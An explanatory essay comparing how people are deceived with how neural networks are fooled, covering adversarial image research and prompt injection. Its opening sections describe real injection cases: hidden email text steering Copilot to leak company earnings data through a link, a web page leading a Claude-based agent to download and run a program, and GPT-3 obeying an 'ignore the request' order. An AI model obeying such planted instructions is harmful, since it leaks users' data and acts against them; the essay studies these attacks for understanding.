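# Human susceptibility to deception and the security flaws of neural networks: how far the comparison holds

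## What is being compared, and how can such a comparison be judged?

People can be deceived, and so, in some sense, can neural networks, the programs behind most of today's artificial intelligence. Con artists, forged websites and optical illusions can lead people into false beliefs and bad decisions. Slightly altered photographs can make image-recognition networks give absurd labels, and instructions hidden in ordinary documents can make language models (neural networks that read and write text) do things their users never asked for. Psychologists study how people are deceived, while computer scientists treat the failures of neural networks as security flaws. Both groups talk of "tricking" and "fooling", but it is not obvious whether they are describing the same phenomenon.

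In an invented example of a familiar kind of fraud, a caller tells a shop's refund clerk that her parcel never arrived, that a supervisor approved the refund yesterday, and that the money should go to a different card because the old one has expired. None of it is true. The clerk doesn't want to make an upset customer go through it all again, so the clerk pays the refund.

Michael Bargury, a security researcher, got a similar result from Microsoft's assistant Copilot in August 2024. Simon Willison, a software developer who logs such attacks, recorded the details. A user asked Copilot to summarise an email. The email also contained hidden text, with an apology for a mistake in the earlier instructions and new instructions to skip the summary, find a fact about earnings in the company's files, and print a link under a line promising the summary. The link varied with what Copilot found in the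 files, so clicking it would send the answer to the attacker.

In both cases, an outsider with no authority lies about what someone else wants or has already decided, and a go-between with access to money or files acts on the lie. Bargury's attack also needed a human mistake to succeed, because the user had to click.

### The vocabulary

Security specialists call the caller's method social engineering, which means manipulating a person into giving access, money or information. A dark pattern is a deceptive interface design that steers users, without any conversation, to an outcome they did not want. An example is a cancellation page with a large bright button for keeping the subscription and a small grey one for ending it.

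A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of adjustable numbers. A training procedure sets these numbers, rather than a programmer. It repeatedly runs the network on many examples, measures the error and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce it.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, to make a model give a wrong answer. The change is called the perturbation, and its permitted size is the budget. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) explains that for images, the budget often limits how much each pixel may change. With a budget of 2 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, a pixel that starts at 120 may end anywhere from 118 to 122. An attack is targeted if the attacker wants a particular wrong label, and untargeted if any wrong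 label will do. Transfer is the tendency of an input built to fool one system to fool another as well.

Adversarial examples differ from blurred or damaged pictures because somebody has searched for them. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes the perturbations as small but "intentionally worst-case", which accidental damage rarely is.

Attacks on language models mostly work through wording. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and words a request to make the model break its own rules. In a prompt injection, an attacker places text in material the model reads to make it do something its user did not ask for. A direct injection is typed straight into an application, and the victim is usually the developer whose instructions the model drops. An indirect injection is left in an email, a web page or a shared document, where the model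 comes across it while working for another user, who is the victim. Bargury's email was an indirect injection.

Deception can do more harm when it targets AI agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a browser or an email account. Willison recorded an early case in October 2024, when the researcher Johann Rehberger let an agent built on Anthropic's model Claude open a web page with instructions to download and run a program. The agent followed the instructions and changed the file's permissions so that the program would run.

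### Where the machine terms came from

The phrase "adversarial examples" in this sense dates from December 2013, when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, set out to find the smallest change that would make an image network give a label of their choosing. Write the image as a list *x* of *m* pixel values, each between 0 and 1, the network as a function *f* from images to labels, the wrong label as *l*, and the perturbation as *r*. The task is then:

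minimise ‖*r*‖₂ subject to *f*(*x* + *r*) = *l* and *x* + *r* ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

Here ‖*r*‖₂ is the ordinary length of *r* (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The last condition keeps the result a valid image. Solving this exactly is hard, so they searched for a compromise between keeping *r* small and making the network favour *l*.

The search succeeded on every image tested, for every network. Random noise is far less effective. On handwritten digits, noise heavy enough to make the figures hardly readable still left a network right about half the time, while perturbations roughly a sixteenth as strong reduced the accuracy of the networks they were designed for to zero.

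Szegedy and colleagues also discovered transfer, in which inputs altered to fool one network fool another, and this surprised them more. When they altered digits to fool one small network, another with half as many units in each layer misclassified 20 per cent of them, while stronger random noise caused no errors. Transfer was uneven from the beginning, with error rates from about 3 to 38 per cent across the five other models they tested on those same digits. It occurred even between networks trained on separate halves of the data, so it could not be a quirk of one network's training.

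The term "prompt injection" is more recent. On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted experiments with GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. Goodside asked it to translate a text into French, but the text was itself an order to ignore the request and print a taunt, and GPT-3 printed the taunt. The next day, Willison (2022) proposed the term in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. It is modelled on SQL injection, an old attack on databases in which a visitor types a command into a box meant for a name and the software runs it.

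So the name comes from a comparison with databases, not con artists. Other readers immediately saw a likeness to tricking people. A short commentary on Willison's posts, also headed *Prompt Injection Attacks Against GPT-3*, drew a parallel with social engineering and imagined the trouble automated call centres might have. The choice of comparison matters in practice because it affects which defences people consider. Programmers deal with SQL injection by passing commands and data to the database separately, whereas a firm whose clerks keep paying out false refunds would probably start with training and a second signature.

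### What makes an analogy a good one

A brain and a computer chip have little in common as objects, but that alone does not invalidate the comparison. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as a likeness in which the same system of relations holds across different sets of elements, whether or not the elements themselves are similar. However, such relations are easy to find, and some are worthless.

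In the 1960s, the British philosopher of science Mary Hesse divided the points of comparison between two things into a positive analogy (what they share), a negative analogy (what they do not share) and a neutral analogy (what nobody yet knows whether they share). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* illustrates this with the old model of a gas as a crowd of billiard balls. Balls and molecules both have mass, but only balls have colour. Whether they have the same cross-section when they collide and scatter is initially a neutral point. Neutral points are the useful ones because they give researchers something to test.

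The similarities and differences between the clerk and the email assistant can be sorted the same way. On the positive side, both had powers the outsider lacked, both received a message from the outsider, and both acted on a false statement in it without anyone breaking a lock or stealing a password. On the negative side, the clerk may hear from the manager tomorrow and remember the caller for years, while the model's adjustable numbers stay the same until a developer changes them. The clerk also heard the whole story, whereas the human user never saw the hidden text in the email.

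The neutral list is longer and more interesting. It includes whether the false story and the hidden line succeeded for the same reason, and whether a warning would help in both cases. In a later attempt, Goodside told GPT-3 in advance that the text might contain directions designed to trick it, and that it must not follow them. It printed the taunt anyway. This was a single informal trial on a model that is now very old, so it is only weak evidence for moving the warning question to the negative list.

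A comparison can't be judged by counting similarities and differences, though John Stuart Mill held something close to that view in the nineteenth century. He thought that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant adds some probability to the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* shows the problem with an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, and "is congruent with", said of line segments, obey the same logical rules. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but it doesn't follow that congruent line segments do.

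Scientists once drew a false conclusion from a real resemblance between heat and fluids. Norton's *The Material Theory of Induction* recalls that heat flows from hot places to cold ones much as a fluid flows, and that scientists therefore concluded that heat, like a fluid, is a substance whose total never changes. By the middle of the nineteenth century, James Joule and others had shown that heat and mechanical work convert into each other. Norton argues that no general rule separates good analogies from bad ones, and that each inference is only as good as the particular fact that supports it, which somebody has to establish.

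Hesse proposed three general conditions for an analogy. The two things should be visibly similar, the features they share should be causally linked to the further feature in question, and there should be no known essential difference between them. Each condition has drawn objections. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve ways in which lightning resembled laboratory electricity and asked whether lightning might also be drawn to metal points, as that electricity was. He knew of no causal link between the twelve shared features and the thirteenth, but his guess was still reasonable, and he called for an experiment to test it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to the third condition because what counts as essential depends on what the analogy is for.

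That objection applies directly to comparisons of people and neural networks. A developer can retrain a model overnight, which matters a good deal to somebody choosing a defence but hardly matters to somebody asking whether clerks and AI assistants make the same mistake.

### Outcome, cause and remedy

The question "Are neural networks fooled the way people are?" is therefore too loose to answer. It combines at least three questions, each with a different kind of evidence.

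- Is the outcome the same? Put a person and a model before the same trap, and see whether both fall into it and whether they make the same mistake.
- Is the cause the same? Find out what in the person and what in the model produces the error, and whether changing that factor changes the error in both.
- Does the same remedy work? Take a measure that protects people, try it on models, and try it the other way round as well.

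In Hesse's terms, a shared outcome is a similarity between two systems, a cause is a relation within each system, and a remedy is the further feature that one hopes to transfer from one to the other. A shared outcome is weak support for a shared remedy unless the outcomes also have the same cause. If clerks pay out because they want to be polite, teaching them to be less polite will help, but the same lessons will help an assistant only if something in it has the same effect as the clerks' wish to be polite.

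The three answers can still differ. Some remedies work whatever the cause. A rule that a second person must approve any refund above a certain sum would limit the damage from a deceived clerk and from a deceived AI agent, because it does not depend on why the first decision went wrong. The same cause may also require different remedies, since a developer can retrain a network on thousands of attacks against itself, which no employer can do with a clerk. Whether the same remedies work for both is therefore weak evidence about whether the causes are the same.

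### Performance and competence

Even the question about outcomes is hard to test fairly. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) borrows the linguist Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between competence, which is what a system knows (the internal rules and states behind an ability), and performance, which is what it does when tested. A native English speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim", whereas someone who speaks only English and cannot follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks the knowledge itself.

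Psychologists who study infants and animals have used this distinction for decades, sometimes to find hidden abilities and sometimes to support the conclusion that an ability is missing. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. But when experimenters used a puppet show, which didn't require the babies to use their hands, the babies stared longer at objects that floated without support because they expected them to fall. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers never learn to speak. Their vocal tracts might have been the reason, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. Since the difference remained even when speech wasn't required, it was safer to call it a difference in competence.

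Firestone argues that comparisons of people with machines need the same care, and lists constraints that could produce a false difference between them. Human sight is sharp only at the centre of gaze, while a network may receive every part of an image at full resolution. Some adversarial perturbations are too small to change a single bit on an ordinary 8-bit colour display, so the screen doesn't show them at all. A person can describe a strange pattern in any words, but many image networks must pick one label from a fixed list and cannot output "looks like a crossword puzzle but isn't one". A network that passes its input straight through from first layer to last may also correspond better to the first rapid stage of human vision than to a long, considered look.

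Experimenters can correct for this by giving the machine a human limit, such as a simulated retina, or by giving people a machine's limit, such as a brief glimpse or a fixed menu of answers. Sometimes it is fairer to give each a different task. Shimon Ullman and colleagues cut photographs down to small patches and found that human recognition collapsed suddenly below a certain size, while networks' recognition declined gradually. They concluded that people and networks recognise objects in fundamentally different ways, but they had selected the patches through experiments on people. When Christina Funke and colleagues used patches selected for the networks, the networks showed the same sudden collapse.

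An obvious worry is that this lets a determined advocate explain away any difference by blaming the test. Firestone answers with a difference that poor eyesight, a restricted menu of answers and a badly matched task could not explain. Junkyung Kim and colleagues reported in 2018 that nine image networks did little better than chance at judging whether two simple shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not clearly above chance after a million. The finding covers networks of that period, but it shows what a real difference would look like.

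The opposite bias is to score other minds against an inflated picture of human ability, which Buckner (2019) calls "anthropofabulation" in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*. A fair comparison for an assistant that follows a stranger's instructions is a real clerk on a busy afternoon, not an ideal clerk who checks everything.

Firestone wrote mainly about vision, and *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) extends the distinction to language models. It also applies to the email case. The user who opened Bargury's email was unaffected by the hidden instructions only because they were invisible on the screen, so the demonstration gives no evidence about the user's judgement. A fair test would print the same lines in black type and ask an office worker, told to summarise the message, what to do next. The worker might well ignore them, and that result would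 be evidence about judgement.

The distinction between competence and performance does not matter to an attacker. A thief who gets the refund does not care whether the clerk knew better but was tired. Performance alone determines how much damage an attack does, and a defender has to plan for it. Competence matters for explaining the cause, because an error that disappears when the clerk has another minute to think needs a different explanation, and probably a different remedy, from one that persists however long the clerk takes.

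## Can an image altered to fool a neural network also fool a person?

Making an adversarial image usually requires access to the network. The attacker uses the network's adjustable numbers to calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the score for the wrong label, shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score, and repeats. Nobody can do this to a brain, so experimenters rely on transfer, which means they build images that fool networks and test whether those images also affect people. Since 2018 they have reported results ranging from no effect to nine in ten answers changed. The results depend heavily on which networks they used to build the images and what they asked people to do.

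### Brief glimpses

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) designed their experiment to favour transfer from networks to people. They built each perturbation to fool ten networks at once, since an image that fools several networks is more likely to fool another. They also added an artificial retina in front of networks, a layer that blurs the picture away from its centre roughly as the eye does, so that the attack could not depend on detail that no person would see. To limit what people could take in, they showed each of 38 participants a picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a burst of high-contrast random patterns. Participants pressed one of two buttons to label the picture as cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. The perturbation could change each pixel by up to 32 brightness levels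 out of 255, which is large for this kind of attack and visible on the screen.

People make mistakes when they see an image only briefly, and any blotchy overlay might cause more of them. As a control, Elsayed and colleagues turned some of the perturbations upside down before adding them. A flipped perturbation changes the pixels just as much but no longer lines up with the picture. On two networks that were not used to make the images, the upright perturbations succeeded between 57 and 89 per cent of the time, while the flipped ones changed fewer than 1.5 per cent of answers. People also made more mistakes with the upright perturbations than with the flipped ones. The difference was clear for pets and vegetables but marginal for spiders and snakes.

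The difference was modest, between 4 and 9 percentage points according to Veerabadran and colleagues, who presented the experiment again in 2023 as the first in a longer series. Not everyone showed it, and with images of cats and dogs, 22 of 35 participants did worse on the upright perturbations than on the flipped ones.

In another condition, neither button was correct. For example, participants saw an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and had to choose between cat and dog. They chose the targeted animal more often, and the same happened with the other two pairs. This is better evidence than the extra mistakes, because a perturbation that merely spoiled the picture should have split choices evenly.

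With no time limit, people generally gave the original label, so the effect seemed to depend on haste. Veerabadran and colleagues later ran an untimed version in which about 50 people classified pictures of cats and dogs. A small difference remained: people misclassified 13.5 per cent of pictures with an upright perturbation and 8.9 per cent of those with a flipped one. The researchers conceded that obstruction might explain some of this, since an upright perturbation follows the animal's outline and may cover the parts that distinguish a cat from a dog.

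### Guessing the machine's label

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, dropped the time limit and changed the question. They told people that a machine had given surprising labels to some pictures, and asked them to guess the labels. The first experiments used 48 "fooling images", patterns that depict nothing in particular but that a network confidently labels as a familiar object. One was a golden blob that the network labelled "bagel".

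When people had to choose between the network's label and a random one from the same set, they picked the network's label 74 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50, and 98 per cent of participants did better than chance. When the alternative was the network's own second choice ("pretzel" for the golden blob), 91 per cent of participants still favoured the first choice. When participants were shown all 48 labels at once, 88 per cent beat chance, and 90 per cent did when the question was simply "What is this?" Zhou and Firestone found similar results with images resembling television static, altered handwritten digits, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer-rendered objects with deceptive textures.

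Most of these percentages are the share of people who did better than chance, even if only slightly. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the same data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* and calculated how often the average person agreed with the network. When people had 48 labels to choose from, they agreed with the network on about 10 per cent of pictures on average, compared with 2 per cent expected by chance. None of 335 participants agreed with it on half the pictures.

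They illustrated the problem with an imaginary crowd of blindfolded participants, each picking one of 48 labels at random for each of 48 pictures. On average, such a person would match the network once. About 26 per cent of the crowd would match it twice or more, and 37 per cent exactly once. Zhou and Firestone had counted everyone who matched twice or more, and half of those who matched exactly once, as agreeing with the network. Their method would therefore count 45 per cent of the blindfolded crowd as agreeing with it.

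Still, 10 per cent is five times the rate expected by chance. Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were making educated guesses. The network labelled one picture, which contained a fluorescent orange curve, "volcano". Next to three random labels, "volcano" may be the only one that fits an orange curve. So the researchers replaced the random labels with "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Across ten pictures with competing labels like these, agreement was 28.5 per cent, barely above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. A separate group who saw the same pictures with random alternatives reached 49.8 per cent. The network had chosen its labels with more than 99 per cent confidence from all 1,000 in its vocabulary, including the competing ones.

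The choice of picture mattered just as much. Each label had several fooling images, and people agreed with the network well above chance when the researchers used the one that others had rated most like the object, but below chance when they used the one rated least like it. The researchers also generated images that looked like static but that networks labelled confidently. People performed at chance on these, and did not do reliably better on any single picture. When people had to choose between competing labels, they did no better on images that had fooled at least nine out of ten networks.

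One can fairly object that this test is biased in the opposite direction. The researchers hand-picked rival labels that suited the pictures, and chose the worst images because people had already rejected them. A low score under those conditions doesn't prove that people and networks have nothing in common. But if they really interpreted these pictures alike, they should still agree when the wrong answers are plausible. The evidence still supports the weaker conclusion that some of the networks' strange labels reflect visible features, such as a colour or a curve, that people can also notice once somebody suggests the label.

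This reading fits a distinction that Zhou and Firestone had themselves drawn between looking like something and appearing to be it. A cloud, for example, can look like a dog without appearing to be one. This difference cannot show up in the answers of a network with a fixed list of labels, or in those of participants who had to press a button. Zhou and Firestone doubted that their participants truly recognised most of the objects. They also did not expect people to manage the task at all with the finest perturbations, such as those that make a network label a panda as a gibbon but leave the photograph looking unchanged.

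### Two versions of one photograph

Those fine perturbations first made adversarial examples famous. They are hard to test on people because the subject of the photograph is much more obvious, so anyone shown a slightly altered photograph of an omelette will call it an omelette. Veerabadran and colleagues got round this by showing participants two altered versions of the same photograph side by side, for as long as they liked, and asking which looked more like a cat. Both pictures show the same omelette, so only the perturbations can influence the choice.

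They ran three experiments of this type online, with 389, 396 and 389 participants and perturbation budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels. In the first, both pictures showed the same kind of object, such as a cat, with one altered to raise networks' scores for "cat" and the other to lower them. The question put to participants was natural, but a perturbation might make a cat more cat-like simply by sharpening the image. The second compared a perturbation towards the wrong class with its mirror image, which changes the picture by the same amount, but one picture might still look more distorted than the other.

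The third experiment dealt with both worries by altering one version of an omelette photograph towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Some blocks of trials asked which version looked more like a cat, and others asked which looked more like a truck. People's answers switched with the question. Neither sharpness nor distortion would explain that switch. However, the question was odd, and participants may have understood it in different ways.

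In all three experiments, people made the choice the networks predicted more often than the 50 per cent expected by chance, by about 3 to 5 percentage points in the first experiment and 5 to 7 in the others. The effect grew with the budget but was already detectable at 2 levels. At that budget in the cat-or-truck experiment, people made the predicted choice on 52 per cent of trials, compared with 85.3 per cent for a network that had not helped to build the images.

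As a rough estimate, if each choice is either determined by the perturbation or made at random, people's score of 52 per cent means that the perturbation determined 4 choices in 100, and the network's score of 85.3 per cent means that it determined about 71 in 100. Inattentive participants pull the human score towards 50 per cent, but the researchers considered that a minor factor.

Elsayed and Mozer (2024) reported in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that participants typically felt their choices were arbitrary. When asked to name the object in a single altered picture, participants made few errors, even at a perturbation budget of 16. The question about the omelettes also has no right answer, since neither omelette is a cat. The experiments refute the old assumption that these perturbations have no effect on people, but they show only a slight influence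 on a forced choice, whereas a network given the same image labels it incorrectly.

People also outperform neural networks on images altered in other ways. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes a test in which people and a range of models identified photographs overlaid with a semi-transparent geometric pattern. People were more accurate at every strength of the pattern, and at the heaviest setting even the best models got wrong about 13 per cent of the pictures that people got right.

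### Perturbations from robust networks

Perturbations had a much larger effect on people when researchers created them by attacking robust networks. These are image models that have undergone adversarial training, which means they were trained on attacks against themselves to learn to resist such attacks. This result may be surprising, since robust networks are harder to fool.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found that altered images can fool people when theiterations come from a network trained to resist adversarial attacks. They used one network design and varied only how much adversarial training it had received. They showed 119 online participants each picture for 200 milliseconds, with no interrupting pattern afterwards, and asked them to choose among nine categories such as dog, frog, bird and crab. Perturbations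 from the ordinary network had almost no effect. With perturbations of the same size from a robust (adversarially trained) network, about 90 per cent of reports no longer named the original animal. When the researchers aimed at a particular category, people chose it about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent expected from guessing.

Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so haste doesn't explain this result. Blending real pictures of the target animal into the photograph, within the same limit on changes to the image, had no effect, so the mere presence of something from the target category doesn't explain it either. The method also worked on photographs gathered from the internet and social media, with people choosing the intended category about 55 per cent of the time. People were still harder to influence than networks, and it typically took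 about twice the perturbation to disrupt their judgements as often as a comparable robust network's.

The budget in these experiments was 30, which sounds close to the 32 levels of 2018 and far from the 2 levels of 2023, but the units are different. Gaziv and colleagues limited the length of the whole perturbation, the measure that Szegedy and colleagues used, and not the change in each pixel. Their pictures have 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 150,528 values, and each value runs from 0 to 1. Spread evenly, a perturbation of length 30 changes each value by

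30 / √150,528 ≈ 30 / 388 ≈ 0.077

That is about 20 levels on the usual 0 to 255 scale, or ten times the smallest limit Veerabadran and colleagues used. This is a kind of average, and a real perturbation may change some values much more and others hardly at all. Conversely, a limit of 2 levels per value on a picture of this size allows a total perturbation length of at most about 3.

These perturbations are small only compared with the distance between two unrelated photographs, which is typically about 130, and with random noise, which the researchers estimated people can tolerate up to a length of 30 and still recognize the object. But their size cannot account for the strength of the effect, because perturbations made using the ordinary network, with the same limit of 30, had almost no effect. The 2018 limit of 32 levels allowed a length of up to 49 on a picture of this size, and produced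 a difference of a few percentage points in hurried viewers.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested whether robust networks divide the world into categories as people do. They used an image generator to search for pictures to which two of four leading robust networks gave different labels with high confidence, such as "lion" and "container ship". They collected 1,008 such pictures and had 60 people choose between the two labels, with ten people judging each picture.

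The pictures look odd, but people mostly agreed about them. The majority answer of the other viewers predicted an individual's answer 85.0 to 86.8 per cent of the time, while the four networks predicted it 48.6 to 51.3 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. The networks did no better on answers that people marked as certain.

Part of that second result follows from the design. When two networks disagree and a person must side with one of them, one network scores a hit and the other a miss, so the four scores must average 50 per cent whatever people choose. But the design did not guarantee that each network would score 50 per cent. If one network had shared people's categories, it would have scored around 86 per cent and lowered the others' scores. Reznik and colleagues confirmed this with simulated viewers, and no network stood out in that way.

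The fairer comparison uses networks that the search had not targeted. Seventeen other robust networks agreed with individual people on 67.3 per cent of the pictures, which is well above chance but well below the 81.3 per cent on which people agreed with one another. Among the seventeen, the networks that resisted attacks better did not agree with people more often.

The two findings are compatible. Adversarial training controls a network's answers only for images very close to ordinary photographs, and Reznik and colleagues searched beyond that range. They also looked for images on which robust networks disagree with one another, whereas Gaziv and colleagues used a single robust network to guide their changes and checked how often people's answers shifted with it. People's answers did so about 60 per cent of the time, and the remaining 40 per cent could include many categories on which people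 and the network differ. A robust network can therefore be a good guide to which changes will affect people without being a good model of what people see.

### When everyone sees a cat

Suppose somebody alters a photograph of a dog until every viewer, given unlimited time, says "cat", and a robust network also labels it "cat". The labels that researchers use to score image networks came from people. If people are the authority on what a picture shows, "cat" is now correct, and the picture has fooled neither the viewers nor the network.

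Elsayed and colleagues questioned whether people in their own study could be said to misclassify an image if human labels define the correct answer. Hurried viewers said "snake" where unhurried viewers said "spider", so the researchers could treat the unhurried judgement as correct and the hurried one as a mistake. This works only when the two judgements differ. The researchers warned that anyone trying to fool people who have no time limit would need a better standard than human labels.

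The problem also affects how researchers measure progress in defending networks. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, attacked their best robust network on a standard test of 10,000 very small photographs, with a budget of 8 levels. The network mislabelled 2,629 of the attacked pictures. Three people and the language model GPT-4 then labelled those pictures, and the researchers judged from their answers that the original object was no longer recognisable in 727. For 39 per cent of those 727, most of the people gave the same "wrong" label as the network.

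Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that people would score only about 90 per cent on the full set of altered test images. All three human raters belonged to the research team, so the exact figure deserves little weight. Even so, a network is marked wrong on some images for giving the answer that most people would give.

Researchers have disagreed about how to define an "adversarial example". *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (2016) defines the right label as the output of an "oracle", which for images is often a group of human annotators. If the group's answer is correct by definition, no image can fool the whole group. Goodfellow, who coined the term, preferred in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) to define it by departure from an absolute standard of correct behaviour. He wrote that human labels may be the best available approximation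 to that standard, but that "human perception is not the definition of truth".

Some tasks plainly have a correct answer that doesn't depend on what people think, even if they all agree. Elsayed and colleagues gave the example of prime numbers. Many people in a hurry would say that 91 is prime, but it is 7 times 13.

Judgements about visual illusions, like those about prime numbers, can be checked without relying on anyone's impression. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length end in arrowheads, one pair pointing outwards and the other inwards, and almost everyone sees one line as longer. A ruler shows that they are equal, so it makes sense to say that everybody is wrong at once. *Adversarial Gain* (2018) suggests "the dress", a photograph people argued about online in 2015, as a possible human counterpart to adversarial examples. Some people saw a white and gold dress and others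 a blue and black one. Checking the dress itself, which was blue and black, could settle that disagreement too.

Deciding whether someone has misidentified an altered photograph of a dog requires a standard for the correct answer, and the obvious candidate is what was originally photographed. The camera was pointing at a dog, so anyone who says "cat" is mistaken, much like a person taken in by a forged photograph. Experimenters follow roughly this rule when they keep the original label. It works well for small changes but has strange consequences for larger ones.

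In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) altered pictures heavily while keeping the network's answer fixed. The pictures came to look like coloured noise, but the network still gave the original label with almost complete confidence. Borji tested only five people, but it is unlikely that anyone could recognise an object in such noise. If the correct label is what the picture originally showed, the network is right and the people are wrong, but few people would conclude that the network sees better.

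The same problem arises with handwritten digits. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes an experiment in which researchers altered digits to try to make people read a different number while the network's answer stayed the same, then asked 40 people to judge the results. If a few extra strokes turn a 3 into an 8, the correct reading is now 8, whatever the digit used to be, and a network that still answers "3" is wrong.

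The question "What is the right label?" can mean either what the picture shows now or what was in front of the camera. Human judgement more or less settles the first. If people and the network all label an altered picture "cat", it shows a cat and has fooled neither. The answer to the second does not depend on any viewer, and if the camera photographed something else, the picture has fooled both. It is inconsistent to judge the network by one standard and the people by the other. The choice of standard makes no difference for the tiny perturbations of the classic attack. A photo of a vase altered by 2 levels per pixel still looks like a vase, so a network that labels it "cat" is wrong by either standard, and people who label it "vase" are right.

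In practice, which question matters depends on what the picture is used for. Zhou and Firestone imagined somebody altering a speed-limit sign so that a self-driving car reads 45 as 75. If the alteration is good enough that human drivers also read 75, they have read the sign correctly in the sense that it now shows 75. But drivers look at signs to learn the legal limit, which is still the 45 that the authority set, as its records can prove. Forged evidence has given every driver who speeds up a false belief about that limit, which is deception in the ordinary sense.

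The 90 per cent result may not be a human version of the networks' weakness, because it need not involve any flaw in the participants' eyesight. The perturbations from robust networks might exploit a blind spot in human vision, or they might just be an efficient way of drawing a frog on top of a dog, as a good illustrator could with a few strokes. Random noise of the same size doesn't mislead people, but that fits both explanations, since random strokes don't draw frogs either. Telling participants that somebody had altered the pictures, and asking what the camera had photographed, would help distinguish the two. If they could usually identify the dog, the picture still contained evidence of it that they had overlooked at first. If they could not, the alteration had removed that evidence, and they could not fairly be blamed for missing the dog.

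## Why do tiny changes fool networks, and do the same causes operate in brains?

Some perturbations transfer from networks to people, so the two must have something in common, but the transfer doesn't show what. Researchers have proposed several causes of adversarial examples, but *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, August 2026) still describes their origin as an open question. Causes that come from adding up many inputs should also operate in brains, while those that come from how a network learned should do so only if the brain learned in a similar way.

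### Small effects that add up

Consider a classifier much simpler than a neural network. It multiplies each of a picture's *n* pixel values by a fixed number, called a weight, and adds up the results. A total above zero means "cat" and a total below zero means "dog". An attacker who may change each value by at most *e* does best by adding *e* wherever the weight is positive and subtracting *e* wherever it is negative, so that every change pushes the total upwards. The total then rises by

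*e* × (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|) = *e* × *m* × *n*

where *m* is the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign.

Suppose a photograph has 150,528 values, as before, the weights average 0.01 in size, and the attacker may change each value by 2 levels out of 255, or about 0.0078 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each change moves the total by only 0.00008, but together they move it by about 12. If ordinary photographs score between −5 and 5, that is enough to change the label of any dog photograph to "cat". Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by about √*n* times the effect of a single change, or 0.03 here.

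Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6 per cent. Changing every pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white raised the error rate to 99 per cent, although people can still read such digits easily. They argued that neural networks fail for the same reason, because designers choose nearly linear components, which are easy to train. Training on random noise hardly helped, as networks trained this way still misclassified 86 to 90 per cent of the attacked digits, compared with 18 per cent for a network trained on attacks.

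*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) directly tests the assumption behind this account. Many networks divide the space of possible pictures into regions and behave exactly linearly within each one. If the account were literally true, a picture and its adversarial version would lie in the same region. The test found them in different regions, and the network's behaviour was less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. These results refute the strict version of the account, but a looser version remains possible, because small effects can also add up in a curved function if most of them continue to change the output in the same direction.

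The same arithmetic could apply to brains, because neurons in the visual system also combine many inputs. However, a neuron's firing rate levels off as its input grows, and it varies from one viewing to the next, so the effect of a small change may be lost in that variation. This explanation gives us a reason to expect some weakness in brains, but we can't use it to tell how much.

### Patterns that predict the label but mean nothing to people

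Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) offered a very different explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They proposed that photographs contain faint patterns that predict the correct label, that networks learn these patterns because training rewards only correct labels, and that attackers then alter the patterns.

Their definitions make this precise. A feature is any function *f* that turns a picture *x* into a number. Let *y* be +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and let *r* be a perturbation within the budget. Then

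- *f* is useful if the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) over all pictures is above zero
- *f* is robustly useful if the average is still above zero after an attacker has chosen the worst permitted *r* for each picture, so that the feature becomes *f*(*x* + *r*).

Suppose some fine texture scores +0.3 on average in pictures of dogs and −0.3 in pictures of cats, and an attacker can shift the score by 0.5 without visibly changing the picture. The texture is useful for telling dogs from cats, but it isn't robust, because an attack can lower the dogs' average to −0.2. Ordinary training doesn't penalize a network for relying on the texture.

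To test whether such patterns exist, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training photograph until an ordinary network gave it a different, randomly chosen label, then relabelled the photograph to match. For example, they labelled a frog with an invisible perturbation towards "ship" as a ship. To a person, the whole collection looked mislabelled. They trained a new network on this collection alone and tested it on untouched photographs with correct labels. It got 63.3 per cent right, compared with 95.3 per cent after normal training and the 10 per cent expected from guessing among ten categories.

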